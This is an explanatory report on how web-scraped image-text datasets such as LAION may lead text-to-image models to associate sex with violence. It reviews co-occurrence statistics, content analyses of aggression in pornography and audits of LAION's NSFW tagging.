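# How web-scraped training data links sex and violence in image models

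## How web images train a model and how co-occurrence is counted

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney produce pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures, which software copies from web pages with little human checking. Some of those pictures are sexual, some violent and some both. Researchers have asked how often sex and violence occur together in the training material, whether a model learns to link them as a result, and how far developers can prevent the link by removing pictures before training or undo it by altering the model afterwards.

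The evidence comes from fields that seldom use the same definitions. Media scholars code pornography, films and games by hand, while computer scientists audit datasets with automatic classifiers or run experiments on models. Comparing their figures requires knowing how a dataset is made and what total each percentage is based on.

### From web page to training pair

Many public image datasets start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages in bulk and publishes the copies. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. In a page's code, an image tag gives the address of a picture and often includes alt text, which replaces the picture when it cannot appear. Alt text is mainly for blind and low-vision readers, whose software reads it aloud, but search engines use it too. The picture and its alt text form a candidate training pair.

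LAION, a group of volunteer researchers and developers, published its method for filtering candidate image-text pairs. For *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) collected image tags with alt text, downloaded the pictures, and dropped duplicates and any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image. They scored the rest with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and discarded every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples. About 400 million pairs remained. For the larger *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) set the threshold at 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest, which removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B.

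CLIP has two parts, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. In training, CLIP receives a batch of image-caption pairs and compares each image with every caption in the batch. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) gives the training objective, which is to raise the probability of the true caption for each image relative to the other captions, and of the true image for each caption relative to the other images. The score in the LAION recipe is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is high when they point in similar directions. Because this score measures only how well the caption fits the image, a violent picture with an accurate caption can easily pass.

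The threshold removes some kinds of content more than others. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs, under a threshold that keeps the best-scoring 30%. Among roughly 400,000 pairs whose source websites they could categorise, 4,104 came from sites in a "not safe for work" category, and 1,038 of those, about 25%, survived. Accurate audits done before and after CLIP filtering will therefore report different shares. The category gives no joint count of sex and violence, because it mixes pornography and nudity with extremism and violence, and it describes the website rather than the picture. Counts also change over time, because LAION released web addresses rather than pictures, and pictures disappear from the web. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used a copy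 fetched in September 2022 that held 90.7% of the original pairs.

Alt text also describes many images poorly. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text, and 10.9% of those with alt text had uninformative words such as "blank". Site owners often write alt text to rank higher in search results. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) found a class of seemingly harmless images in LAION-400M whose alt text contained sexual or offensive terms. The number of captions containing a word can therefore differ from the number of images that show what the word describes.

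### How a model learns from the pairs

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In training, software adds random noise to a picture from the dataset and gives the model the noisy picture along with its caption. The model predicts the noise, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the error. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, using the prompt in place of a caption. A CLIP text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that steer this process.

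The model trains only on pictures and the words that came with them, with no separate labels for violence. If a fifth of the pictures captioned with a sexual term also show violence that the captions do not mention, a model that reproduced its training data faithfully would put violence into about a fifth of the pictures it made for that term, without any request for it. Real models depart from this proportion because developers filter the data and adjust the model after training, and because common sampling settings favour some outputs over others.

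### Co-occurrence, association and composition

Discussion of these models often runs together three claims that need different evidence.

Co-occurrence means that the same image, caption or scene in a dataset contains both sex and violence. A researcher can establish it by counting, without running a model. A model has an association between the two if it produces or recognises one more readily when the other is present. To show this, a researcher has to run the model and compare, for instance, how often violence appears in its sexual output and in its other output. Composition is a model's ability to combine concepts it has seen only separately.

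The distinction matters most for remedies. If a model produces images of sexual violence only because it learned from such images, removing them from the training data should end the behaviour. But if the model can combine concepts, it may still depict sexual violence using what it learned about sex from some images and violence from others.

Girrbach and colleagues measured both co-occurrence and association, but for gender rather than for sex and violence. For each of several thousand words for social roles and traits, they calculated the proportion of women in the LAION-400M pictures whose alt text contained the word. They then had two versions of Stable Diffusion generate pictures for the same words and calculated the proportion of women again. A straight-line fit from the data explained 63 to 64% of the variation in the models' output, and 57 to 71% for CLIP, depending on the test images.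 This is a strong link, with about a third of the variation left to indirect pairings, non-linear effects or the model itself. The Stable Diffusion result relies on an approximation, because the training pictures came from LAION-5B, whose mix the researchers expected to resemble that of LAION-400M.

Evidence on whether image models can combine familiar features in new ways is clearest when researchers control every training picture. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models from scratch on drawings of simple shapes. They withheld some combinations from training but included every individual value, such as each colour. With four shapes, eight colours and three quarters of the combinations in training, the models drew every withheld combination correctly. Accuracy on withheld combinations was near 40%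 when each shape had appeared with only two colours on average, and reached 100% with six or more. Adding more pictures of the same pairings did not consistently improve accuracy. The models still failed on some pairs of features, and when asked for a withheld combination of shape and number of objects, they got the shape right 10% of the time, even with three quarters of the combinations in training. Sethi and colleagues leave open how far these results apply to natural images.

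It is hard to know what a large public model was not trained on. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, tested a model on a cow jumping over a candlestick and searched its training captions for both nouns. Two captions matched, but neither described that scene. One listed the crests on a page of an old book, including a cow on one crest and a candlestick on another. A search for paired words can therefore count a combination that no picture shows. For SDXL, a widely used public model, Bradley could not determine whether the combination had been in the training data, and the same uncertainty applies to any claim that a commercial model composed something new.

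### Counting in 1,000 images

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 images, 100 are sexual and 50 are violent. Each total includes the 20 images that are both sexual and violent.

| | Violent | Not violent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Not sexual | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 100 sexual images, 20 are violent, so P(violent | sexual), the probability that a sexual image is violent, is 20%. Of the 50 violent images, 20 are sexual, so P(sexual | violent) is 40%. Of all 1,000 images, 20 are both, or 2%. All three figures describe the same 20 images, and a headline could use any of them.

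The joint share of 2% is P(violent | sexual) × P(sexual), here 20% × 10%, so it can't be calculated from P(violent | sexual) alone. P(sexual) can vary widely between collections. If only 10 of the 1,000 images were sexual and 2 of those were violent, P(violent | sexual) would still be 20%, but the joint share would be 0.2%. Likewise, calculating the joint share from P(sexual | violent) requires P(violent). A content analysis of pornography samples only sexual material, so it can estimate P(violent | sexual) for that material but not the share of a web-scale dataset that is both sexual and violent.

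The next step is to ask whether 20 joint images is a lot. If sex and violence fell independently of each other, 10% of the 50 violent images would be sexual, which makes 5. The collection holds four times that many. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio:

PMI(sexual, violent) = log [ P(sexual and violent) / ( P(sexual) × P(violent) ) ] = log [ 0.02 / (0.10 × 0.05) ] = log 4

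The PMI here is the logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39 in natural logarithms or 2 in base 2. A PMI of zero means the two occur together as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means less often. The measure is symmetric: sexual images are four times as likely to be violent as images in general (20% against 5%), and violent images are four times as likely to be sexual (40% against 10%).

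PMI does not measure how much of a collection is both sexual and violent. In a collection of 10,000 images with 100 sexual, 50 violent and 2 both, the number expected to be both by chance is 0.5. PMI is again log 4, although only 0.02% of the collection is both. PMI also depends on what the collection leaves out. If a collection contains only 100 sexual images and 20 of them are violent, the number expected by chance is also 20, so PMI is zero. A study confined to pornography therefore cannot show that violence is more associated with sex than with other subjects, however much violence it finds.

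The ratio is unstable for rare pairs, because one extra image can double it. Qu and Xie, who used PMI to predict CLIP's accuracy, kept only the 21,718 words that occurred more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M's captions. They treated those words as a proxy for what the pictures show. Their printed formulas divide by the number of distinct words, whereas the definition above divides by the number of items. This adds the same constant to every pair's PMI, which does not affect rankings or correlations, but a PMI of zero no longer means that a pair occurs together as often as chance would predict.

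### What counts as sexual and what counts as violent

Every number in the table depends on the definitions of "violent" and "sexual" chosen before counting. "Violent" may cover visible injury, coercion, rough sex between consenting adults, or gore with no attacker in view. "Sexual" may cover only sexual acts, or also include any nudity, or even a clothed person in a sexualised pose. Suppose the original count treated consensual rough sex as violent, excluded gore with no attacker in view, and counted only sexual acts as sexual. The table below changes one of these choices at a time, again with invented numbers.

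| Definition | Sexual | Violent | Both | P(violent given sexual) | P(sexual given violent) | Expected by chance | Ratio to chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original count | 100 | 50 | 20 | 20% | 40% | 5 | 4.0 |
| Leave out 12 images of consensual rough sex | 100 | 38 | 8 | 8% | 21% | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Add 50 non-sexual images of gore | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Add 100 images of nudity or sexualised poses, 5 of them already in the violent group | 200 | 50 | 25 | 12.5% | 50% | 10 | 2.5 |

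A wider definition of "sexual" here lowers the share of sexual images that are violent and raises the share of violent images that are sexual. Two honest researchers could therefore look at the same 1,000 images and disagree about whether the overlap had grown.

Pornography researchers disagree most sharply about how to treat consent when defining violence. Miller and McBain (2021) reviewed studies from 2005 to 2020 and concluded that extreme sexual violence such as rape is rare in mainstream pornography, while acts that some people would call violent, such as spanking, are common. The count can therefore depend largely on how researchers classify the milder acts. Carrotte, Davis and Lim (2020) found differing definitions across the 23 video studies they reviewed in *Sexual Behaviors and Violence in Pornography*. McKee (2015) writes in *Methodological issues in defining aggression for content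 analyses of sexually explicit material* that most content analyses define aggression without regard to consent, and so fail to separate it from some positive acts. McKee would include consent in the definition. That is harder to do for a training dataset than for a film, because a single picture with a few words of alt text doesn't show what came before or after.

Studies also differ in what they count. A study that codes whole videos counts a video as violent if one minute of it is violent, even though most still frames from that video would show no violence. Kureshi, Butterby and colleagues found that one in eight titles shown to first-time visitors on three popular pornography sites described sexual violence. This is closer to a count of captions than of pictures, because titles are text.

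Dataset audits usually rely on a classifier for these decisions. The classifier that Schuhmann and colleagues built for LAION-5B labels both pornography and merely "sexy" pictures as not safe for work. A separate tag for otherwise inappropriate content covers weapons and violence, but pornographic concepts are among the most common under it, so a picture with both tags may not contain any violence.

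Classifiers also make mistakes, and when most images are harmless, even a small error rate greatly distorts the counts. An early version of the LAION-5B classifier caught 96.45% of the unsafe images in a hand-checked test set and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. At those rates, it would flag about 96 of the 100 sexual images in the invented collection and about 72 of the 900 others. If the false alarms were unrelated to violence, and a coder identified the violent images without error, the apparent P(violent | sexual) would drop from 20% to about 13%, and the ratio to chance from 4 to about 2.6.

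## Content analyses of pornography, film, advertising and games

Media researchers were counting violence in pornography long before anyone trained image models on web pictures; the earliest study in the review by Carrotte and colleagues appeared in 1986. Coders look for violent acts within sexual scenes, so these studies measure the share of sexual material that contains violence. Published figures range from about 1% to 88%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers chose the videos and defined aggression, and some studies that made similar choices report fairly similar figures.

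### How a content analysis works

In a content analysis, researchers count how often particular things appear in films or pictures. They draw a sample, write a codebook that defines each thing to look for, train people to apply it, and measure how often those people agree.

Shor and Seida (2021), in *Aggression in Pornography*, coded 409 videos from Pornhub, a free streaming site, for aggression. They counted twelve kinds of act, including spanking, hair pulling and choking, as "visible aggression" regardless of how the recipient reacted. A second measure, "non-consensual aggression", applied only when a performer resisted, asked the partner to stop or was plainly unhappy, and the partner carried on. The coders also timed the aggressive acts and noted whether each video's title suggested aggression. Two graduate students practised on five videos, discussed the results with Shor, and then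 coded the whole sample separately. The team settled disagreements by discussion, and Shor watched every video as a further check.

Raw agreement flatters a codebook when the thing to be coded is rare, because two coders who answer "no" almost every time will agree almost every time. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

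A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The students matched Shor's coding 95% of the time on titles and 89% on visible aggression, but titles had the lower kappa, 0.74 against 0.78. The kappa formula implies that chance would have produced about 81% agreement on titles, most of which suggested no aggression, and about 51% on visible aggression. Non-consensual aggression had the highest kappa, 0.82. The exact share of running time had the lowest, 0.43, although most of those disagreements were five seconds or less.

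A high kappa shows that coders apply a rule in the same way, but not that the rule is good. Two teams could each reach 0.8 with codebooks that classify the same scene in opposite ways. Many studies in this field do not establish even this consistency. Carrotte and colleagues found few details about coders and many weak measures of agreement in the studies they reviewed. They rated eight of the studies at low risk of bias, eleven at medium and four at high. Small projects may rely heavily on one person. In *Hijab Pornography* (Mirzaei, Zare and Morrison, 2021), a study of 50 videos from a single niche genre, one primary coder handled 42 of them.

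### What the 23 reviewed studies found

The review covers material made between 1961 and 2015, with more than 8,000 scenes and 5,000 videos. Carrotte and colleagues judged the studies too different to pool into one estimate, so they reported ranges. Extreme acts of violence appeared in 1–3% of videos, rape in 0–6% and spanking in 5–75%. The targets of violence were nearly always women.

The summary range for rape is narrower than the range in the detailed results. Most studies of tapes and DVDs found rape in 0–8% of scenes, and two internet studies found it in under 1% of videos and 6% of scenes, respectively. But two older studies counted whole videotapes instead of scenes, and found rape in 20% and 51% of them. The first covered only 20 tapes, which students had picked off the shelf at a rental shop. The second, by Cowan and colleagues, covered 45 tapes with 443 sex scenes, or about ten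 scenes per tape.

Those last figures are closer to the others than they look, because 7% of scenes and 51% of tapes can describe much the same material. If 7% of scenes depict rape and these scenes are scattered at random over tapes of ten scenes each, the chance that a tape contains at least one is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

For milder acts the review's figures differ most between DVDs and internet video.

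| Act | Two DVD studies (share of scenes) | One internet study (share of scenes in which a woman is the target) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spanking | 71–75% | 27% |
| Gagging | 54–59% | 19% |
| Slapping | 34–48% | 4% |
| Hair pulling | 31–37% | 3% |
| Choking | 21–28% | 1% |

Carrotte and colleagues tentatively suggest that these acts are more common on DVD than online, but the evidence is thin. The two DVD studies share at least one author and reported much more aggression than other work in the review. The internet figures come from a single study by Klaassen and Peter, who coded the first scene of the 100 most viewed videos on each of four sites. The apparent difference between media could therefore be a difference between research teams.

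The ranking of acts is more reliable, and spanking is the most common in both columns. Punching, kicking, torture and killing are almost absent from nearly every sample. One exception is a 1986 sample to which the researcher deliberately added violent tapes.

### Why estimates run from 1% to 88%

Estimates of physical aggression in pornography vary widely. Bridges, Wosnitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Aggression and sexual behavior in best-selling pornography videos*, found it in 88.2% of scenes. Carrotte and colleagues compare this with 13% of internet videos in a 2010 study by Gorman and colleagues and 1% of scenes in a 2005 study by McKee. Shor (2018), in *Age, Aggression, and Pleasure in Popular Online Pornographic Videos*, instead gives McKee's result as 1.9%.

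| Study | Sample | Did apparent consent rule an act out? | Physical aggression |
|---|---|---|---:|
| McKee | 642 scenes from the 50 most popular videos of two mail-order firms | Yes | 1% of scenes |
| Gorman and colleagues | 45 free internet videos, found through a search engine | No | 13% of videos |
| Bridges and colleagues | 304 scenes from 50 best-selling or most rented DVDs | No | 88% of scenes |

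The highest and lowest figures differ because the studies treated consent differently. Popularity does not explain the gap, since both McKee and Bridges's team drew on lists of the titles that sold or rented best. McKee counted an act as aggressive only if it appeared non-consensual, and by that rule found no spanking, slapping or bondage in 642 scenes. Bridges's team counted acts regardless of the recipient's response, and found spanking in about three quarters of scenes.

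Gorman's team did not require a lack of consent either, so something else must explain its low figure. It looked at free internet videos, taking every fifth one from the first sites that a search returned, whereas Bridges's team looked at commercial DVDs. Gorman's 13% represents six of only 45 videos, and even a properly random sample of that size would give a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 26%. That whole range is far below the 88% that Bridges's team found, so the choice of material and the coders' judgement must account for most of the difference.

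#### The dispute over consent

McKee argues that coders should take consent into account, because an act that nobody means as harm and that the recipient does not try to avoid is not aggression in the ordinary sense. According to Shor and Seida, Bridges's team replies that pornography requires performers to show enjoyment after almost anything that happens to them. If coders must see displeasure before they record aggression, they will record almost none of the aggression that occurs. Bridges's team therefore counted as aggression "any purposeful action causing physical or psychological harm to oneself or another person".

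In the 172 popular pornographic videos that Shor analysed, female performers displayed pleasure in 85% of those with visible aggression and 63% of those without. The comparison covers whole videos, so the display may not have followed the aggressive act. Still, a coder who looks for distress will find little of it in such videos.

Shor and Seida interviewed more than 120 regular viewers of pornography, and most said, without prompting, that they judged whether an act was aggressive mainly by whether it was consensual. Viewers can judge only the consent they are shown, and some said they wondered whether a performer had much choice. Shor and Seida argue that showing consent matters even when it is not authentic, because it teaches viewers that aggression is acceptable only with the other person's agreement.

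The dispute is still open. *Pornography Violence Exposure Scale* (Estévez-García, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire on what people watch, tested on 2,181 young adults in Spain. It classes content as violent by the act on screen, even if the scene presents that act as negotiated, on the reasoning that viewers may pick up the act as a pattern of behaviour either way. The questionnaire measures what viewers report seeing, so it does not estimate how much violent material exists.

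Coding the same videos under both definitions is a fairer test of how much the definition matters. Shor, alone or with colleagues, has done this for several samples from Pornhub, most recently in *The Rise of Spanking, Hitting, and Strangulation* (Shor and Liu, 2025).

| Sample | Visible aggression | Non-consensual aggression |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shor: 172 popular videos, chosen partly by performers' ethnicity | 43% | 15% |
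| Shor and Seida: 76 random videos | under 40% | about 9% |
| Shor and Seida: the 70 most watched videos | under 13% | 1.4% |
| Shor and Liu: 255 most viewed videos, 2000–2024 | 43.9% | 1.6% |

The consent rule reduces measured aggression in every sample, by a factor ranging from about 3 to about 27. The low percentages represent very few cases, one video out of 70 (1.4%) and four out of 255 (1.6%). If the same reductions applied to the 88% that Bridges's team found, they would leave between about 3% and about 30%. The larger reduction comes close to McKee's result, but with the smaller one, the choice of videos or stricter coding would have to explain the wide gap that remains.

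The count of acts is probably the more usable of the two for a training dataset, since a still picture may well show a raised hand or a grip on the neck but seldom shows consent. However, it is mostly a count of spanking, so it would be wrong to present it as a count of assaults.

### Larger samples, and whether aggression is rising

The largest hand-coded study of free online pornography is *A Descriptive Analysis of the Types, Targets, and Relative Frequency of Aggression*, by Fritz, Malic and colleagues (2020). They coded 4,009 heterosexual scenes and found at least one act of physical aggression in 45% of those from Pornhub and 35% of those from XVideos. The most common acts were spanking, gagging, slapping, hair pulling and choking. According to the summary by Mirzaei and colleagues, spanking appeared in about 32% of scenes and every other act in less than 13%. Thompson and Marshall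 report in *Research Spotlight*, a summary written for a campaign group, that the team selected the videos at random between autumn 2013 and spring 2014, years before the study was published.

The sampling error is small with thousands of scenes, and other studies found similar shares. In Shor and Seida's random sample of Pornhub videos, the share was just under 40%. *Sexual violence as a sexual script in mainstream online pornography* (Vera-Gray, McGlynn and colleagues, 2021) cites a New Zealand government study that put the share on Pornhub at close to 35%. A reasonable working estimate for free online video from the 2010s is therefore that 35–45% of videos contain at least one act that an act-based codebook would call aggressive. The 88% figure from best-selling DVDs seems a poor guide to what a web crawler would have found.

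Estimates for popular videos vary. Shor and Seida found visible aggression in under 13% of the most watched videos, a third of the rate in their random sample, which suggests that audiences do not particularly seek it out. Yet Shor found it in 43% of 172 popular videos, probably because the two samples defined "popular" differently. The 13% figure covers the top of the site's overall list, while the larger sample also included the most watched videos within categories defined by performers' ethnicity, and rates differed sharply between those categories. Shor and Golriz (2019), in *Gender, Race, and Aggression in Mainstream Pornography*, report visible aggression in three quarters of videos with Asian women and more than half of those with Latina women, both higher than for white or Black women. These groups are small, and the book lists only 29 videos that pair an Asian woman with a white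 or Asian man, but the differences show that a sample's make-up can greatly affect its average.

Fritz and colleagues, who studied only heterosexual scenes, found that women were the target in 97% of scenes with aggression and responded neutrally or positively far more often than negatively. Seida and Shor (2021), in *Aggression and Pleasure in Opposite-Sex and Same-Sex Mainstream Online Pornography*, studied 210 popular Pornhub videos, divided equally between male, female and mixed couples, and found aggression more often in the same-sex videos. "Nearly always women" is therefore a fair summary of the targets in heterosexual pornography only, and a web scrape will also contain a good deal of same-sex pornography.

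Shor co-wrote two studies with different findings on whether aggression in pornography is rising. Shor and Seida examined 262 videos uploaded from 2008 to 2016 and found no significant rise in visible or non-consensual aggression, or in any single aggressive act. Aggression fell from nearly 13% of the average video's running time to under 3%. Shor and Liu later examined videos up to 2024 and found that visible aggression had nearly tripled since the 2000s.

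*Aggression in pornography has tripled over 25 years, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports details of the study from an interview with Shor. The share of videos with visible aggression rose from around 20% in the early 2000s to 55–60% in the past decade. Most of the increase was in spanking, which rose from under a fifth of videos to more than half. Choking was absent from the earliest videos but appeared in 15% of those from the 2020s, and hitting also became more common. Non-consensual aggression, verbal aggression and aggressive titles did not change significantly.

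The earlier null result was weaker than it seemed. With about 30 videos for each year, a yearly share near 40% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a gradual rise. The new study is also limited, because its 255 videos are spread over 25 years and all come from one site's most viewed list. It found spanking in 39% of its sample, while the earlier count of the 70 most watched videos found it in only 7%. The longer time span may explain part of this difference, and the way each team drew from the list may explain more.

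A rise of this size means that the date of the pictures matters when estimating what a dataset contains. A crawl collects both old and new uploads, and if Shor and Liu are right, the popular pornography in a 2026 crawl would include more choking than that in a 2014 crawl, even if the share showing visible distress had not changed.

### Video titles as potential captions

If a site repeats a video's title in the alt text of its preview image, the title becomes that image's caption in a scraped dataset.

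Vera-Gray and colleagues found that one title in eight described sexual violence. Their software recorded the front pages of the three most popular pornography sites in the United Kingdom every hour for six months in 2017 and 2018. It did not interact with the pages, so that the sites would keep showing it what a first-time visitor sees. After the researchers removed repeats, titles in other languages and titles that described nothing, 131,738 remained. They searched these for keywords and read the matches to discard irrelevant ones, which left 15,839 titles describing sexual violence, or 12%.

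The 12% figure is based on the World Health Organization's broad definition of sexual violence, which centers on coercion, so many of the titles involve no physical force. The largest group, 5,785 titles or 4.4% of the sample, describes sex between family members. Physical aggression and assault account for 5,389 titles, or 4.1%. Covert filming and other abuse involving images make up a little over 2%. Coercion and exploitation account for 2,698 titles, which is also a little over 2%, although the share is printed as 1.7% in the article. Some titles belong to more than one group. Excluding titles that qualify only because of a family relationship would lower the total to between 7.6% and 8.4%.

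The 4.1% figure is the most relevant to sex combined with violence in pictures, but it could be too high or too low. The most common titles in that group use aggressive words for a sexual act, which may be only a figure of speech. But the team left out titles that presented the content as consensual bondage or sadomasochism, which the act-based studies of videos would count. It also expected to have missed misspelt titles and wording outside its keyword lists.

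The choice of keywords can greatly change how much sexual violence a title search finds. The word "rape" occurred in three of the 131,738 titles, and only one was relevant. Someone who searched for that word alone would conclude that sites hardly ever advertise sexual violence, but the longer lists found thousands of titles. The results also depend on which words a site permits and which its uploaders prefer, and these can change while the videos stay the same.

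Shor and Seida found that Pornhub titles suggesting aggression fell from nearly 40% of their sample in 2008 to about 5% in 2016. Over the same years, the share of videos with visible aggression mostly stayed between 30% and 50%, with no clear trend, so the change in titles does not seem to reflect a change in the videos.

The newer sample has a similar gap. According to Dolan, about 10% of titles suggested aggression, while 44% of the videos contained it. Even if every video with an aggressive title contained aggression, roughly three quarters of the aggressive videos would have had titles that didn't suggest it. A violent frame captioned with such a title would enter a dataset labeled as ordinary sexual content, and a search for violent words in captions would miss it.

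### How often violent material is sexual

All the figures so far come from samples of sexual material. A web-scale dataset also contains violent news pictures, film stills, game art and advertisements, and estimating what share of these is sexual requires other kinds of sample.

Researchers have studied the overlap between sex and violence in several media. Stankiewicz and Rosselli (2008) looked at women in magazine advertisements, Dill and Thill (2007) at video game characters, Bleakley and colleagues at films, and others at slasher films. The usefulness of each study depends on how its material was selected. Magazine advertisements are not chosen for being sexual or violent, so a coder can in principle count those that are sexual only, violent only, both or neither. They are also still pictures with words attached, which makes them the closest of these media to the image-text pairs used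 in training. But advertisers and editors have vetted them, and they represent a small, polished part of what a crawler collects.

Every film in a slasher sample is violent, just as everything in a pornography sample is sexual, so a study of slasher films can estimate how much violence is sexual only within that genre. In any genre, counting by film will also overstate how often sex and violence appear together in stills, because a film can have a love scene in the first hour and a shooting in the second without showing both in any one frame. Counting by character has the same weakness, since one character may take part in both at different times.

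One pornography study could in principle measure both how often sexual scenes contain aggression and how often aggressive scenes contain sex. In 1986 Palys sampled 150 videotapes and coded 2,102 scenes that contained sex, aggression or both. Carrotte and colleagues report that 24% of the aggressive scenes included punching or kicking and 16% included an actual or attempted killing. Other studies find those acts in 0–3% of pornographic scenes. The violence in these tapes seems to have been of a different kind when it was not tied to sex, but Palys had added 25 tapes from a list of titles that had faced obscenity charges, which made the sample more violent than what the shops stocked.

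If that pattern holds more widely, an automatic audit that used a violence detector trained on fights, weapons and blood would tend to understate the overlap between sex and violence. Pornography seldom shows those things, and the detector would tend to miss the spanking and choking that make up most of the violence that human coders record there.

### From videos to scraped stills

It is uncertain how these counts apply to a dataset of still pictures, first because the unit changes from a video to a single frame. Shor and Seida found that in videos with visible aggression, the aggressive acts took up about 6% of the running time. If just under 40% of videos contain such acts, and those videos are about as long as the rest, a frame drawn at random would show one about 2% of the time.

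A crawler, however, collects the preview images that a site or uploader has picked to attract clicks, rather than random frames, along with photographs that never belonged to a video. The share of aggressive images could be far above 2% if uploaders favour aggressive moments for previews, or below 2% if they favour faces and bodies. Vera-Gray and colleagues saved preview images that could help show which they favour, but analysed only the titles because coding images by hand for more than 100,000 videos was not feasible.

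Some studies have coded still pornography by hand. In *Violence and sexual violence in pornography*, Scott and Cuvelier (1993) coded every picture and cartoon in *Hustler* magazine from 1974 to 1987. Individual images are the right unit of analysis, but a single American magazine from before the web poorly represents pictures on millions of sites.

Across media and research teams, spanking has been common and severe violence rare, and women have tended to be the targets in heterosexual material. It is reasonable to expect both patterns in the sexual part of a scraped dataset of still images. The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Most of the samples consist of videos chosen because they sold, rented or streamed well, whereas a crawler copies pages regardless of how many people visit them.

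The samples that researchers call random are limited by how and where they were drawn. Shor and Seida used Pornhub's shuffle function, and Fritz and colleagues drew from two sites. Sexual pictures also appear on blogs, forums, shops, art sites and personal pages, and no study in this literature has sampled those sources in proportion to their share of the web.

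## Audits of the LAION image datasets

LAION publishes its datasets, so outside researchers can check what a scrape of the web contains. Since 2021 they have found pornography, depictions of sexual violence, hateful captions and links to child abuse material. None of the audits described below counts images that are both sexual and violent. The closest to such a count is a 2023 study that compared the captions of sexual images with those of other images.

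### Searches of LAION-400M

LAION-400M came with a search page that returned the pictures CLIP rated as the closest matches to a typed word. Users soon complained that harmless searches brought up pornographic and violent pictures.

Birhane and colleagues tested the search page as it stood on 12 September 2021. They entered everyday adjectives, words for female relatives, and names of nationalities and ethnic groups, and the page returned pictures that had clearly come from pornographic websites. Some depicted rape, and others were altered photographs of female celebrities. Even terms with only a weak link to women or femininity returned such results.

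This establishes that LAION-400M contained depictions of sexual violence, but not how many. The team did not count the results, and a search page shows the closest matches rather than typical ones. The results also depend on CLIP as well as the dataset. If CLIP itself links a word to sexual imagery, such pictures will rank at the top however rare they are in the dataset, a possibility Birhane and colleagues raise.

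### Listed words in captions

To bypass the search page, the team downloaded the text records for all 413,871,335 pairs. For three of the search terms, "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "Nun" and "Latina", they extracted every caption containing the term and checked whether the caption or the picture's web address also contained any of seven listed words. LAION had already used a CLIP estimate to flag each picture as "NSFW", "unsure" or "unlikely" to be NSFW.

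| Term | Captions with the term | Of these, with a listed word | Flagged NSFW | Flagged unsure | Flagged unlikely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 | 2,291 | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 | 863 | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 | 5,724 | 4,013 |

LAION had described its NSFW flag as cautious, meaning that it erred toward false alarms rather than missed images, and had estimated that less than 1% of the dataset was NSFW. Yet the flag marked only 1.4% of the search results for "Desi" as NSFW and rated 79% as unlikely to be NSFW. Birhane and colleagues concluded that the flag was unreliable as a filter.

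The word list also has problems. Four of the seven words are sexual or obscene and one names sexual violence, but "hot" and "adult" have many innocent uses. If the check also accepted matches inside longer words, "hot" would have matched "photo", which is common in captions and image URLs. Some of the 9,327 "Desi" hits that LAION's flag rated unlikely may therefore have been harmless. The table shows that the flag and the word list disagree badly, but not how often each was wrong. Checking a few hundred disputed pictures by hand would give a fair estimate.

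The counts also can't give a joint rate for sex and violence. The team reported one total for all seven words, so readers can't tell how many hits came from the word for sexual violence. A separate total would not have helped much, because that word was almost absent from the pornography titles that Vera-Gray and colleagues searched, and outside pornography it appears in news captions.

The percentages cover only the 89,051 captions that matched the three terms, about 0.02% of LAION-400M. The team chose those terms after the search page had returned pornography for them, so the results do not represent the dataset as a whole. Judging how unusual 34% is would require the same count for ordinary captions.

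### The two tags on LAION-5B

The 2021 audit prompted LAION to improve its tagging for LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues tagged most of the offensive pictures rather than deleting them, so that researchers could study them, and advised against using the dataset in products.

LAION's NSFW score ranges from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). To build the training set for it, LAION took pictures from LAION-400M that CLIP matched closely to certain keywords and added art from two other collections, for a total of about 682,000 pictures in five classes. Two classes, neutral pictures and drawings, counted as safe. The other three, about 274,000 pictures, covered pornography, sexual drawings and "sexy" pictures. The team first trained an ordinary image classifier, then replaced it with a small network that takes CLIP's embedding of each picture as input. LAION reported that 3% of LAION-5B was NSFW.

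The first version of the NSFW classifier wrongly flagged about 8% of safe test pictures, and at that rate false alarms alone would have exceeded 3% of the dataset. Either the later version flagged pictures more selectively, or the safe pictures in the dataset were easier to recognise than those in the test set. LAION reported that the later version was 96.1% accurate on 3,000 hand-labelled pictures. However, if 3% of pictures are NSFW, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 97% accurate on a representative sample. Recall, the share of NSFW pictures that the classifier catches, is a more informative measure for a filter, but it can't be calculated from accuracy alone.

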